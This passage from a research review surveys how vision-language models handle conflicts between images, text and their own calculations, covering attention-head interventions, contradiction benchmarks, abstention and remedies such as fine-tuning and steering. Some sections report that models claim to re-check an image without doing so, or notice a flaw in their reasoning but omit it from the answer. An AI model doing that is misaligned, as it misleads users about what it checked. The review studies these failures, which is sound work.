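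Forcing a head shows that it can influence an answer, and disabling it shows whether the model needs it. Hua et al. and Ortu et al. forced heads, while Lietzow et al. and Rudman et al. disabled them. Ortu et al. also applied their change to 100 random heads, with little effect. But their selected heads were concentrated in the final layers, so random heads from those layers would have been a stricter comparison. Kadir and Sonntag's main forcing test used one model and one strength of forcing, so it doesn't overturn the earlier findings. But the damage from cutting heads off from the image also appeared in several other recent models. Overall, the evidence from disabling heads or cutting them off from the image looks stronger than the evidence from forcing them.

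### Is the overruled answer still there?

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model calls a blue banana yellow, it has registered the blue but answered from memory anyway, rather than failing to register the colour. The evidence comes from 493 pictures of recoloured objects and ten models with up to 72 billion parameters.

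They recorded each model's internal vectors for the blue banana and for an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between them:

encoding strength = ‖h_blue − h_yellow‖

If the models failed because they missed the colour, the distance should be smaller in failures than in successes. It was significantly smaller in only one of the ten models, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which failed on only 33 pictures. In three models it was significantly larger, and in the other six the difference was not statistically significant. The average distance in successes ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 times the average in failures, with the highest ratio in LLaVA-v1.5-7B (p = 0.002).

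Similarly, probes could distinguish the visual attribute in early layers, with almost the same confidence whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. This is good evidence that the pictures' altered colours affect the network's internal activity even when the answer doesn't reflect them. It is weaker evidence that the network represents the colour itself, such as "blue", because a probe might instead detect that a banana looks odd. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific colour labels would better test whether the network encodes the colour or something correlated with it.

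The evidence about arbitration is harder to accept. The study counts a success when the visible colour has a higher final score than the remembered colour. Among the seven smaller models, success had a correlation of 0.847 with the gap between these two scores, and only 0.198 with encoding strength. But the gap only measures how far apart the scores are, so it can't explain why one is higher.

The causal experiment has a similar problem. The researchers copied the vectors from a yellow-banana run into a blue-banana run, and 60% to 84% of the answers changed from the visible colour to the usual one. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens, so the models clearly use the information in those tokens. But the copied vectors came from a picture of a yellow banana, so a model that uses them should answer "yellow". None of the 900 patched examples changed from yellow to blue, as expected,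 because nothing in the copied vectors favours blue. The experiment only turned correct answers into wrong ones, so it can't show what caused the models' original errors.

The second half of the title has decent support, at least against the idea that the colour never enters the network. The first half is plausible but unproven, because a signal that a probe can read easily may still give the model only weak evidence for the word "blue". A reasonable weighting of image and memory could then still produce "yellow". In InternVL2, strengthening the visual signal in an early layer raised accuracy by up to 3.8 points, but strengthening it where the visible colour first overtakes the remembered one added at most 0.3. That fits a weak signal at least as well as faulty arbitration. Putting the same blue on an object with no usual colour, such as a mug, would help distinguish the two explanations.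 If the model named the mug's colour confidently and still called the banana yellow, memory would be the likely cause of the error.

When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activity only at the last position in the sequence, where the model produces its answer, at most 1% of answers flipped. This appears to contradict Lietzow and colleagues, who changed answers by intervening at the same position. However, the two groups studied different contrasts and intervened at different depths. If information about a colour is still spread over the image tokens in the middle of the network, it can reach the last position later, so replacing activity there too early would have little effect. Zhang and colleagues saw answers switch from layer to layer, which also suggests that the outcome often isn't fixed until late in the network.

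### Calculated results against visual impressions

All of these experiments involve objects, colours, counts or common facts, and the model usually answers in a word or two without written reasoning. Apart from the larger models that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested, the experiments cover open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Model size may well matter, since the image of a blue strawberry swayed the answers of the larger Qwen and PaliGemma models less than those of the smaller ones.

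No published study appears to trace a calculated intermediate result inside a network while a misleading visual impression competes with it. The closest work examines the reverse case, in which written reasoning overrides an image.

Lyu and colleagues planted false statements in models' reasoning about photographs, charts, and mathematics problems shown as images of a page. The models recovered more often on charts (69%) and mathematics (78%) than on photographs (50%). The researchers also measured the models' attention to the image just after the false statement. In nine of 12 comparisons, it did not clearly differ between responses that recovered and responses that adopted the falsehood. When MiMo-VL-7B adopted a false statement about a photograph, its attention was 3.9 times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the image, almost the same as when it recovered (3.8 times).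 Attention to the right place was evidently not enough for recovery, although these measurements are only correlational.

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) studied naturally occurring errors. They took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered wrongly after reasoning, cut the reasoning off at several points, and measured the probability of each option. Before any reasoning, the right option was slightly more probable than the wrong one the model eventually chose (0.285 to 0.268). A quarter of the way through, the wrong option was ahead (0.285 to 0.266), and it stayed ahead. The wrong option had to be ahead at the end because the researchers selected wrong answers, but the early change suggests that the errors often began in the first steps of reasoning.

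They also replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and kept the written reasoning unchanged. At the end of the reasoning, the real picture raised the right option's probability by 0.074 and the wrong option's by 0.015, so it still favoured the right answer. When Pan and colleagues shifted some attention from the text to relevant parts of the image at the answer step, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks. This is causal evidence that the balance of attention at the answer step can occasionally decide an answer.

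The same procedure could test for visual override. A researcher would collect responses in which the written calculation is right but the final answer is wrong, then keep the calculation fixed and replace the picture with a blank one. If the final answer became correct, that would show that the picture had caused the error. Patching could then narrow down the cause. In the parabola problem, the researcher would copy the image tokens from a version of the figure without the dot at T into the failing run and check whether the answer returned to 0.01. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-5.4 because its internal activity isn't public, so researchers would first need to find an open model that reliably makes the same mistake.

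## Tests of whether models notice a contradiction

Suppose a model has to find the slope of f(x) = x² − 6x + 5 at x = 2, and the question comes with a graph. The derivative is 2x − 6, so the slope is −2 and the function is falling. But the vertical axis of the graph is inverted, so the curve rises on the page. A model can check its calculation with two substitutions:

f(1) = 1 − 6 + 5 = 0

f(3) = 9 − 18 + 5 = −4

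The function drops by 4 over a distance of 2, so the secant has a slope of −2. Since x = 2 is halfway between the two points, the tangent there has the same slope, by the midpoint property of parabolas. The calculation is right, and the curve seems to rise because of how the vertical axis is numbered. Wen and colleagues suggest similarly simple checks for model-drawn diagrams, such as confirming the right angles before relying on them.

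Noticing the contradiction could mean any of four things here:

- Detecting it when asked: the model says "no" if someone asks whether the graph and the calculation agree.
- Mentioning it unprompted: the model gives the slope and adds that the curve seems to rise.
- Locating it: the model points to the inverted axis.
- Declining to answer when nothing resolves it, for instance if the axis had no numbers and the formula might contain a misprint.

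A model that correctly answers a yes-or-no question about whether an image and text agree may still miss a contradiction while solving a problem. The question reveals that there may be a mismatch and what to compare, and a guess is right half the time. A model asked only to find a slope may never compare the image with the text, and one that correctly answers "no" may be unable to identify what is wrong.

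### Detecting a mismatch when asked

*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, by Jia, Du and colleagues, introduced MMKC-Bench, which has 1,593 items and 2,701 images. The researchers kept each image but altered its description, for example by calling the Sydney Opera House the Eiffel Tower, misinterpreting a gesture, or giving the wrong birth year for Elon Musk. In the coarse test, a model is given the full evidence and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it contains a conflict. In the fine test, it is given only one sentence of the evidence. The table shows the share of real conflicts that each model detected.

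| Model | Wrong name | Wrong gesture or symbol | Wrong fact | Wrong fact, one sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87% | 89% | 51% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44% | 72% | 67% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 82% | 76% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 78% | 69% | 72% |

Average accuracy on the coarse test was between 75% and 79%, and Jia and colleagues conclude from this that models can reliably detect conflicts. But the average includes items without a conflict. InternVL3-8B missed more than half of the wrong names and still averaged 75%, because it almost never flagged a correct one. The wrong facts also test memory more than vision, since details such as a birth year aren't visible in a photograph.

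The models sometimes used false facts that they could detect when asked. In another part of the benchmark, they answered ordinary multiple-choice questions using the same kind of altered evidence. GPT-4o mini detected 76% of the wrong facts when asked about conflicts, but gave the wrong fact as its answer 43% of the time. These figures add up to 119%, so if both tests used the same items, it must have both detected and repeated at least 19% of the wrong facts. Repeating them may be reasonable deference to the evidence supplied, but a user who saw only the answer would not know that the model could have flagged the wrong fact.

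Detection also gets harder when a model has to combine several clues. *CrossCheck-Bench* (2025) contains about 15,000 questions on real material with planted contradictions. A product page might show a luxury logo beside a suspiciously low price. The 13 models tested did worse as the questions moved from matching what they saw to finding logical contradictions. In one published case, a model read the individual item correctly but failed both the question that required combining it with other information and the one about the conflict.

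### Mentioning it unprompted

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested whether models notice missing objects, ambiguous references, contradictions and impossible requests. OpenAI's o3 identified 83.5% of these problems when the prompt asked about them explicitly, but 31.5% when it had to notice them while doing something else. *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?* (2025) tested ten models and likewise concluded that they can criticize faulty inputs but rarely do so unless prompted to. When the image and text disagreed, most of those models relied more on the image.

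Newer models also usually fail to say that a question is flawed. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions, many of them from mathematics and science benchmarks. The questions cover 12 kinds of flaw, including contradictions between image and text, missing images and ambiguous instructions. A model gets credit only if it explicitly says that something is wrong. The average score was 33.2%. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort scored 31.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking scored 40.2%, and three Qwen3-VL models scored between 53.3% and 60.0%.

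Every question in the main test has a flaw, so a model that always reported a flaw would score 100%. Qwen3-VL's lead may therefore come partly from a greater tendency to report flaws, whether or not they exist. Adding questions without flaws would show how often each model reports one by mistake.

Li and colleagues also compared the models' reasoning with their final responses. Reasoning models often identified the flaw while thinking but left it out of the answer. On the slope problem, such a model would work out that the axis is inverted and then reply only "−2". The answer would be correct, but it wouldn't explain the mismatch to a user looking at the graph.

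Some benchmarks give models credit even if they don't explicitly report a contradiction. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) built SciFigBench from 250 charts in scientific papers. In one test, they added two or three false claims to a chart's caption and asked eight models to describe the chart. A model resists a false claim if its description follows the image, even if it never mentions the discrepancy, so a model that silently corrected every error would score the maximum of 1 here and zero on MMPCBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 0.89, and Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.05.

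Another SciFigBench test is closer to a conflict between a graph and a number. The question presents a false value as true, for example that a method makes about 20 errors when the chart shows 14, and then asks for a comparison with another method. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91 for resisting these false values and GPT-5.2 scored 0.75. Oamen and colleagues conclude that questions about chart elements that don't exist are harder to resist than false values, but GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly worse with the false values.

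### Locating the contradiction

*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can identify which statements or parts of an image disagree, using real inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in scientific papers. Depending on the task, the model chooses the correct description of the inconsistency, chooses a fix, or matches the two parts of the paper that conflict. Because the question "What is the inconsistency?" reveals that there is one, a model could do well on this test but never notice such errors when summarizing a paper.

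MMPCBench has the opposite design. It scores a model's diagnosis only if the model has objected unprompted. A diagnosis gets 2 points if it identifies the exact flaw, 1 if it is relevant but misses the root cause, and 0 if it is unrelated. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.79, even though it objected to fewer than a third of the questions. The Qwen3-VL models objected more often but diagnosed the flaws less precisely, with averages as low as 1.36. Across the 14 models, the overall score correlated much more strongly with how often a model objected (0.97) than with the quality of its diagnosis and response (0.39).

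GPT-5.1 probably objected to the most obvious flaws, which are also likely to be the easiest to explain, so its high average doesn't mean that it could have diagnosed the others.

### Declining to answer

Models nearly always decline to answer when an entire figure is missing, at least if the response format gives them that option. In *Seeing Is Solving*, Croteau and Heffernan tested six models on 376 middle-school mathematics problems that require the figure. Each model tried every problem three times with the figure and three times without it. Without it, the models declined in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts.

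These refusals were partly prompted, because every response had to include a field stating whether the problem was solvable. The models also refused in 6.7% to 31.7% of attempts when they had the figure. Grok-4 had the highest refusal rate both with and without the figure, so some of its apparent caution was a general tendency to refuse.

The results are very different when the figure is present but part of it is unreadable. For SciFigBench, Oamen and colleagues blurred labels and values that nobody could recover from the rest of the chart, then asked about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded that it couldn't read them in 71% of cases. No other model exceeded 19%, and GPT-5.2 reached 8%. In one example, GPT-5.2 replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. When it only had to describe the chart, it mentioned the unreadable part more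 often, 23% of the time.

Unlike a problem with missing information, a contradictory problem contains too much. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that models abstain when evidence is absent but try to reconcile contradictory evidence. High refusal rates on problems without figures therefore don't reliably predict what a model will do when a figure and a calculation disagree.

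In *When Image and Text Disagree*, Catapang (2026) directly measured responses to contradictions with CMC-Bench, which has 3,768 items based on charts and exam questions. In each item, the image and text both support the correct answer, only one does, or neither does. Four open models lost 17 to 46 percentage points of accuracy when the sources disagreed. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of the conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers to 51.9%.

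The drop in accuracy somewhat overstates the failure, because a model gets no credit for reporting a conflict that cannot be resolved. Catapang similarly argues that benchmarks that combine abstention and fabrication into one hallucination score make a cautious model look like one that invents answers.

Abstaining more often isn't always better. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts one or more of three sources (image, sound and text) and checks whether a model abstains at the right time. Models abstained too often when one source was still good and too rarely when all three were corrupted. In one item with no usable source, a model read a passage about the horse in *Black Beauty* and answered that it was a cat, reasoning that being born on a farm fits the life of a cat.

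### When a model checks its own reasoning

None of these benchmarks makes a model compare a root or slope it has calculated with a graph. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest with a test called VisualSwap, which uses 800 pairs of nearly identical images, three-quarters of them from mathematics benchmarks. The same question has a different answer for each image in a pair. After a model reasons about one image, the researchers replace it with the other, add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning, and let it continue. If the model does look again, it should find that its earlier reasoning doesn't fit the new image.

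In a second version, the user sends the reminder as a new message. The table shows accuracy without a swap and after each kind of reminder.

| Model | No swap | Model's own reminder | User's reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

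The largest thinking model could answer at least 84% of the questions from either image alone, but it usually kept to its old reasoning after promising to look again. It recovered when the user reminded it, which shows that it could still read the new image with all the old reasoning in its context. The two Qwen3-VL thinking models made similar promises on their own in 93% and 97% of their responses. Swapping the image at one of these spontaneous promises didn't help, so the inserted sentence wasn't the problem.

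VisualSwap is an artificial test, because images don't normally change while a model is thinking. A model may have reasonably learned that what it read a moment ago is still there. The test also measures text overriding an image. In visual override, the calculation is right, and the model needs to look again and work out why the image seems to disagree. A model that doesn't really look can't do that, but VisualSwap doesn't show what would happen if the model did look.

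Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to weak attention to the image. Attention rose after both kinds of reminder, but by about twice as much after the user's. However, attention started from a lower level in the version with the user's reminder, which weakens the comparison. In one layer of the largest thinking model, attention afterwards was almost identical (1.20 with the model's reminder and 1.21 with the user's), and in three neighbouring layers it was 18% to 29% higher with the user's. These differences alone seem unlikely to explain a 51-point difference in accuracy.

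Doubling the attention weight on the image raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8%, so attention is part of the cause. But the user's reminder raised it to 67.5%, which suggests that a request from the user does more than increase attention to the image. Perhaps it also prompts the model to start the problem again.

Reflection sometimes corrects a misreading. After the swap, Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct still reached the right answer 61.3% of the time with only its own reminder. Models also sometimes recovered after Lyu and colleagues planted falsehoods in the models' reasoning, and Chung and colleagues attribute some of the improvement in diagram reading after training on text to reflective reasoning. An ordinary misreading may also be easier to catch than a swapped image, because it can lead to an impossible result, such as a triangle whose angles add up to 200°. Still,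 a second look in the transcript doesn't guarantee that the model has checked anything.

Models also need enough output tokens to check for a contradiction. *ChitraMiti* tested them on geometry diagrams with contradictory written descriptions, but limited responses to 64 tokens. The models also did about as well with the accurate description alone as they did with the diagram added, so they had little to gain from looking at the diagram. The reported losses of 2 to 12 points are rough as well, because the scores with contradictions come from 200 problems and those without come from the full 1,000.

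### Proposed reasons for weak checking

The standard design has no component for comparing an image with a calculation. This may explain why models often fail to check one against the other, but that effect is inferred. The near-zero interaction term measured by Barua and colleagues fits this explanation, since disagreement between two sources hardly changed how their models combined them. The VisualSwap results count against it as a full explanation, because the same network, with no new component, checked the image far more successfully when the user asked.

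Training data may also explain why models miss contradictions. *CrossCheck-Bench* points out that models learn mainly from images and text that agree, so they get little practice at finding contradictions. *CLASH* (2025) reports that older models rarely identified contradictions between a picture and its caption. Qwen2-VL-7B did so 1.3% of the time, and otherwise followed the image (50.1%) or the text (47.6%) about equally often. Fine-tuning on contradictory pairs improved detection, which shows that practice helps, but not that a lack of it caused the original failure. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that training on isolated image-text pairs leaves models unused to weighing several sources, but they didn't test this.

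Training rewards may also contribute, though this is an inference. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer doesn't reward a model for reporting a mismatch or penalize it for an answer that contradicts its own working. *AutoRubric* (2025) documents cases on a standard visual mathematics benchmark where the reasoning supports one result and the final answer gives another. Visual override would produce the same pattern, but the published cases don't establish that an image was responsible.

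The thinking models' larger losses in VisualSwap fit the explanation based on rewards. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, while the ordinary version lost 17.9. But thinking models also write more, and accuracy fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the old reasoning, so length could account for much of the difference. A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, reward only one for reporting mismatches, and compare how often they notice new mismatches.

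Oamen and colleagues propose a related "must answer" bias, in which training models to be helpful pushes them towards a definite reply. Consistent with this, GPT-5.2 was more open when describing a chart than when answering a question about it, but they didn't vary the training. *Position* (2026) argues that models attend mainly to the objects a question names and don't search the rest of the image for relevant evidence. In the slope problem, the question names the function and the point x = 2 but not the vertical axis, where the explanation lies. This account is also inferred.

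Finally, the chain of thought may not show which source determined the answer, which makes failures harder to find and correct, whatever their cause. VisualSwap shows that a model can say it is checking something without checking it effectively. The written steps can also be unreliable when the answer is correct. Croteau and Heffernan examined 68 problems that at least one reasoning model had solved and all the other models had failed. In 15 of the 68 correct responses they reviewed, the written steps misread the figure.

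## Trials of prompts, procedures and training

Testing a remedy also gives evidence about why a model fails. Suppose a model solves a problem from the text alone and from the image alone, but fails when given both. If processing the two separately and comparing the answers fixes the error, the model read and calculated correctly but failed to combine the text and image. If the error disappears only when someone corrects the model's reading of the figure, the model misread the figure.

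A remedy can also look more effective than it is if it teaches the model to disregard images. Misleading graphs will no longer cause errors, but the model will ignore accurate graphs too. Its results on ordinary inputs, where the sources agree, help show whether the model has learned to check images or only to rely on the other source instead.

### Solving from each source separately

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried three procedures on their mismatched pairs. On the connectivity problems, they work like this:

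- Asking for mismatches: the model gets the drawing, the matrix and the usual question, with an added instruction to answer "Mismatch" if image and text contradict each other.
- Guided steps: one prompt tells the model to try the image alone, then the text alone, and then to compare the results. If a source isn't enough to answer the question, the model should extract whatever is relevant. It can again answer "Mismatch".
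- Separate runs: the model answers once with only the drawing and once with only the matrix. A third run gets the two answers and compares them.

Half of the test pairs matched and half didn't, so a model that never reports a mismatch has 50% accuracy. The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to calculate the share of real mismatches a model caught and the share of matching pairs it wrongly flagged. The table gives both rates for GPT-4o, in that order, and its best accuracy with any of the procedures.

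| Task | Asking for mismatches | Guided steps | Separate runs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 41% / 5% | 18% / 1% | 79% / 16% | 81.3% |
| Convexity | 84% / 9% | 71% / 5% | 91% / 21% | 87.3% |
| Roots | 47% / 3% | 40% / 2% | 100% / 63% | 72.0% |
| Science | 68% / 11% | 53% / 3% | 80% / 21% | 79.3% |
| Photographs | 80% / 28% | 68% / 20% | 69% / 31% | 76.3% |

The failure to combine sources is clearest on connectivity problems. GPT-4o could usually solve these from either source alone, but it caught only 41% of the contradictions when both were in one prompt. Using a separate run for each source nearly doubled that rate. The guided steps did worse than the plain request, although they involve the same work as the separate runs. Perhaps the model tends to repeat its first answer instead of working out a second one when that answer and both sources are in its context.

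On the root problems, separate runs caught nearly every mismatch but also flagged 63% of the matching pairs. GPT-4o found only about a third of the roots from the expression, and a wrong factoring disagrees with the plot even when the expression hasn't been altered.

Three of the tasks have only two possible answers, and for these it is easy to predict how well separate runs should do. The comparison gives the right verdict if both answers are right, or if both are wrong. If p is the accuracy from text and q the accuracy from images, and the errors are independent, the expected accuracy is:

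pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| Model and task | Text alone | Image alone | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, convexity | 92.2% | 92.5% | 86% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, connectivity | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, connectivity | 83.6% | 84.3% | 73% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o, photographs | 97.4% | 67.7% | 67% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, photographs | 97.7% | 30.6% | 31% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, photographs | 95.7% | 12.6% | 16% | 10.2% |

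Llama's 10.2% is far below guessing because it called most true statements false when it had only the photograph. With a matching paragraph, its two answers therefore disagreed, and it reported a mismatch. With an altered paragraph, both answers were "false", so it reported no mismatch. The formula compared the answers correctly, but the one from the photograph was nearly always wrong.

The predictions are close enough to suggest that few of the errors come from comparing two finished answers. Separate runs work well only for a model that can already solve the problem from each source. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama scored between 48.8% and 55.3% on connectivity and roots with all three procedures. Stronger models may need less separation.

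### Correcting the reading of a figure

Syal, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education*, tested a procedure that includes a human. They gave 44 textbook physics problems that require a figure to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which got 34 of the 132 answers wrong. For each wrong answer, the researchers asked the model to describe the figure, corrected any visual detail it had misread, and then asked it to solve the problem. They could correct, for example, the direction of a force arrow or the value of an intercept, but could not mention formulas or physical principles.

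| Type of error | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Misread figure | 17 of 17 |
| Wrong assumption or physics concept | 4 of 9 |
| Mixture | 7 of 8 |

In the 17 cases of misreading, the models evidently knew the physics. The figure was still in the conversation when they solved the problem, but it never overrode the corrected description. In Tonglet and colleagues' experiment with misleading charts, by contrast, giving models their own extracted tables barely helped while the chart was present. Those models were older and smaller, and their tables sometimes contained errors. The charts were also misleading, while the physics figures were ordinary.

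The results for wrong assumptions are harder to interpret. An accurate description can't help a model that has chosen the wrong principle, yet GPT-5 corrected four of its six wrong assumptions. Claude and Gemini corrected none of their three.

Syal and colleagues had no control group of wrong answers that were simply retried, some of which would have come out right by chance. They also used the dialogue only on wrong answers, so how much it would harm correct ones is unknown. Because a person has to read the figure correctly first, the procedure is more useful for diagnosis, or for a tutor working with a student, than as an automatic fix.

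*See, Think, Use* (2026) describes a more systematic diagnosis. In one probe, the model draws boxes around the objects named in the question. In another, a description written by a person replaces the image. The results separate wrong answers into failures to see, to think and to use what the model saw, much as in MathLens. A variant uses the model's own description, written in a separate turn with an instruction not to solve the problem. This would automate the physics dialogue, but without anyone to correct the description.

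### Training on questions with false premises

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called MMMC from questions like the one about the surfing dog's missing ball. It has 20,000 questions about photographs, all with false premises of this kind. They compared three remedies:

- A prompt that tells the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions.
- Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with correct replies.
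- Reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples, with a reward of +1 if the reply means the same as the reference reply and −1 if it doesn't.

The table shows how often the models went along with the false premise or otherwise described things that weren't there, as judged by GPT-4o models.

| Model | Original | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
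| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate in every model, but it was unstable. InstructBLIP's replies became long and repetitive during training, and its score on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, fell by three-quarters. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores hardly changed on most ordinary benchmarks. The prompt left GPT-4o's rate at 57% and made the smallest Qwen model much worse.

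Every question in this version of MMMC has a false premise, so a model could do well by learning to say that the thing asked about isn't there. The ordinary benchmarks might not reveal this, because their questions look different. A fair test also needs similar questions with true premises.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, ran that test on six newer models. They used a later version of MMMC that pairs each false-premise question with a true-premise one about the same image. They also tested their own method, CAER, which adds a small network that estimates the probability of a conflict. CAER then inserts one of two learned sets of vectors into the model's input, so that the model either answers normally or corrects the question. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3.5-9B. The last column gives the share of questions that must have a false premise before the remedy prevents more errors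 than it causes.

| Remedy | False premise | True premise | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 74.3% | |
| MMMC prompt | 67.4% | 72.9% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.7% | 65.5% | 28% |
| CAER | 81.2% | 55.9% | 50% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 23.3 points on questions with false premises and lowered it by 8.85 points on questions with true ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 28% of questions have false premises (the solution to 23.3c = 8.85(1 − c), where c is that share). Real users probably ask far fewer such questions, so all three remedies would tend to lower this model's overall accuracy. They could still be worthwhile where accepting a false premise is much worse than wrongly rejecting a true one.

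Liu and colleagues attribute CAER's losses mainly to imperfect labels in the data, but the results on their second dataset, about agriculture, suggest a bigger problem. The task there is only to judge whether a statement matches a picture. CAER raised the share of conflicts that LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 detected from 52.8% to 86.8%, but lowered its accuracy on matching pairs from 88.3% to 53.8%. The average of the two barely changed, from 70.6% to 70.3%. The model answered "no" more often but got no better at distinguishing conflicts from matches. Fine-tuning raised the average to 80.2%, so it did make the model better at this task.

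The trials by Lyu and colleagues are closer to a conflict between an image and a model's own reasoning. Prompting models to check the sentences planted in their reasoning also made them wrongly revise true statements, and steering their attention failed. Fine-tuning on examples of recovery from false statements worked, and the improvement carried over to a framing of the false statement that wasn't in the training data, which is decent evidence that the models learned to check. But the image was right in these trials, so the same training might even encourage a model to abandon a correct calculation when an image is misleading.

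*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer alone doesn't distinguish faulty perception from faulty logic. It proposes having the model write what it sees in separate blocks, which training can then supervise directly. For visual override, the reward would also need to cover the step from the calculation to the final answer.

### Changing which source a model trusts

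*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* tests four remedies for models' unstable preferences between passages given as text and passages given as pictures. The first is a prompt instructing the model to consider both kinds of evidence. The second, steering, takes the average difference in internal activity between responses that follow the text and responses that follow the image, and adds it to the model's activity as it writes. The third, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of answers to prefer the true answer to the one in a misleading picture. The fourth is fine-tuning on data that includes true answers to questions with misleading pictures, and examples of images that contradict a claim.

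The table gives the gap between image-following (positive) and text-following (negative) before and after each remedy. All but the first row are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Remedy | Picture first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (GPT-5.4) | +1.8 → +71.3 | +63.4 → +80.5 |
| Prompt | −69.0 → −17.5 | +73.8 → +45.7 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −38.6 → −87.0 | +77.8 → +60.0 |
| Preference optimization | −68.9 → −88.1 | +68.5 → +65.6 |
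| Fine-tuning | −69.0 → −67.1 | +73.8 → +52.0 |

Steering and preference optimization made the model rely more on text whichever source came first, so they did not balance its reliance on the two sources. The prompt helped Qwen but made GPT-5.4's imbalance much worse. Fine-tuning moved both gaps towards zero, though one only slightly.

When shown a single picture, the fine-tuned model still followed misleading ones 83.3% of the time, down from 92.9% before fine-tuning, and followed reliable ones 83.9% of the time, up from 80.4%. The reliable pictures contradicted mistaken memories, so the model hadn't simply learned to stick to what it remembered. But the rise from 80.4% to 83.9% may amount to only two answers, since those percentages match 45 and 47 out of 56. It is safer to conclude that fine-tuning didn't reduce the use of reliable pictures.

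*Beyond Modality Preference* (November 2026) describes a more precise way to control the preference, without training. The researchers ran a model on a conflict, on the image alone and on the text alone. They then patched single attention heads from the single-source runs into the conflict run and, using only ten examples, kept the 30 heads out of more than 1,000 that moved the log-odds most strongly in both directions. To make the model favour one source, they changed the attention scores in those heads:

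- Tokens of the trusted source: score + αc
- Tokens of the other source: score − αc

Here c is the head's relative influence, close to 1 for the strongest head, and α is 30. Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so in the strongest head this multiplies the ratio of attention between the two sources by e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, leaving practically none for the other source. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on four sets of conflicts.

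| Benchmark | Image answers, original | Steered to image | Text answers, original | Steered to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCD (coloured shapes) | 93.1% | 100% | 6.9% | 100% |
| MC² (photographs) | 47.3% | 79.5% | 42.2% | 86.8% |
| CLASH (photographs) | 66.7% | 81.2% | 28.2% | 97.0% |
| CorrelationQA (riddles) | 20.1% | 46.9% | 51.2% | 58.9% |

The choice of heads matters. On MC², steering random heads from the same layers towards the image gave only 54.8%.

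CorrelationQA comes closest to testing visual override, because its text contains the right answer and its images are misleading. One item describes a giraffe but shows a zebra. Steering towards the text reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 15.6 points but raised the share of correct answers by only 7.7. About half of the answers that stopped following the image were apparently still wrong, so the image can't have been the only cause of error.

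Steering requires someone to specify which source to trust, so it can't teach a model to check the sources itself. When the trusted source is known, removing the other one is simpler. On MC², Qwen3-VL-8B got 85.4% right from the image alone, compared with 79.5% with steering. However, removing the text lowers accuracy when the sources agree, since adding matching text raised accuracy to 94.5%.

To keep that benefit, the researchers built an adaptive version that compares the model's predictions from each source alone and steers strongly only when they differ. Its detector caught 83% of the conflicts in the calibration set but wrongly flagged 26% of the matching pairs. The adaptive version needs two extra runs besides the steering itself, which raised the average response time from 0.23 to 0.28 seconds. Like the separate runs of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, it will struggle when the model can't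 read one of the sources.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

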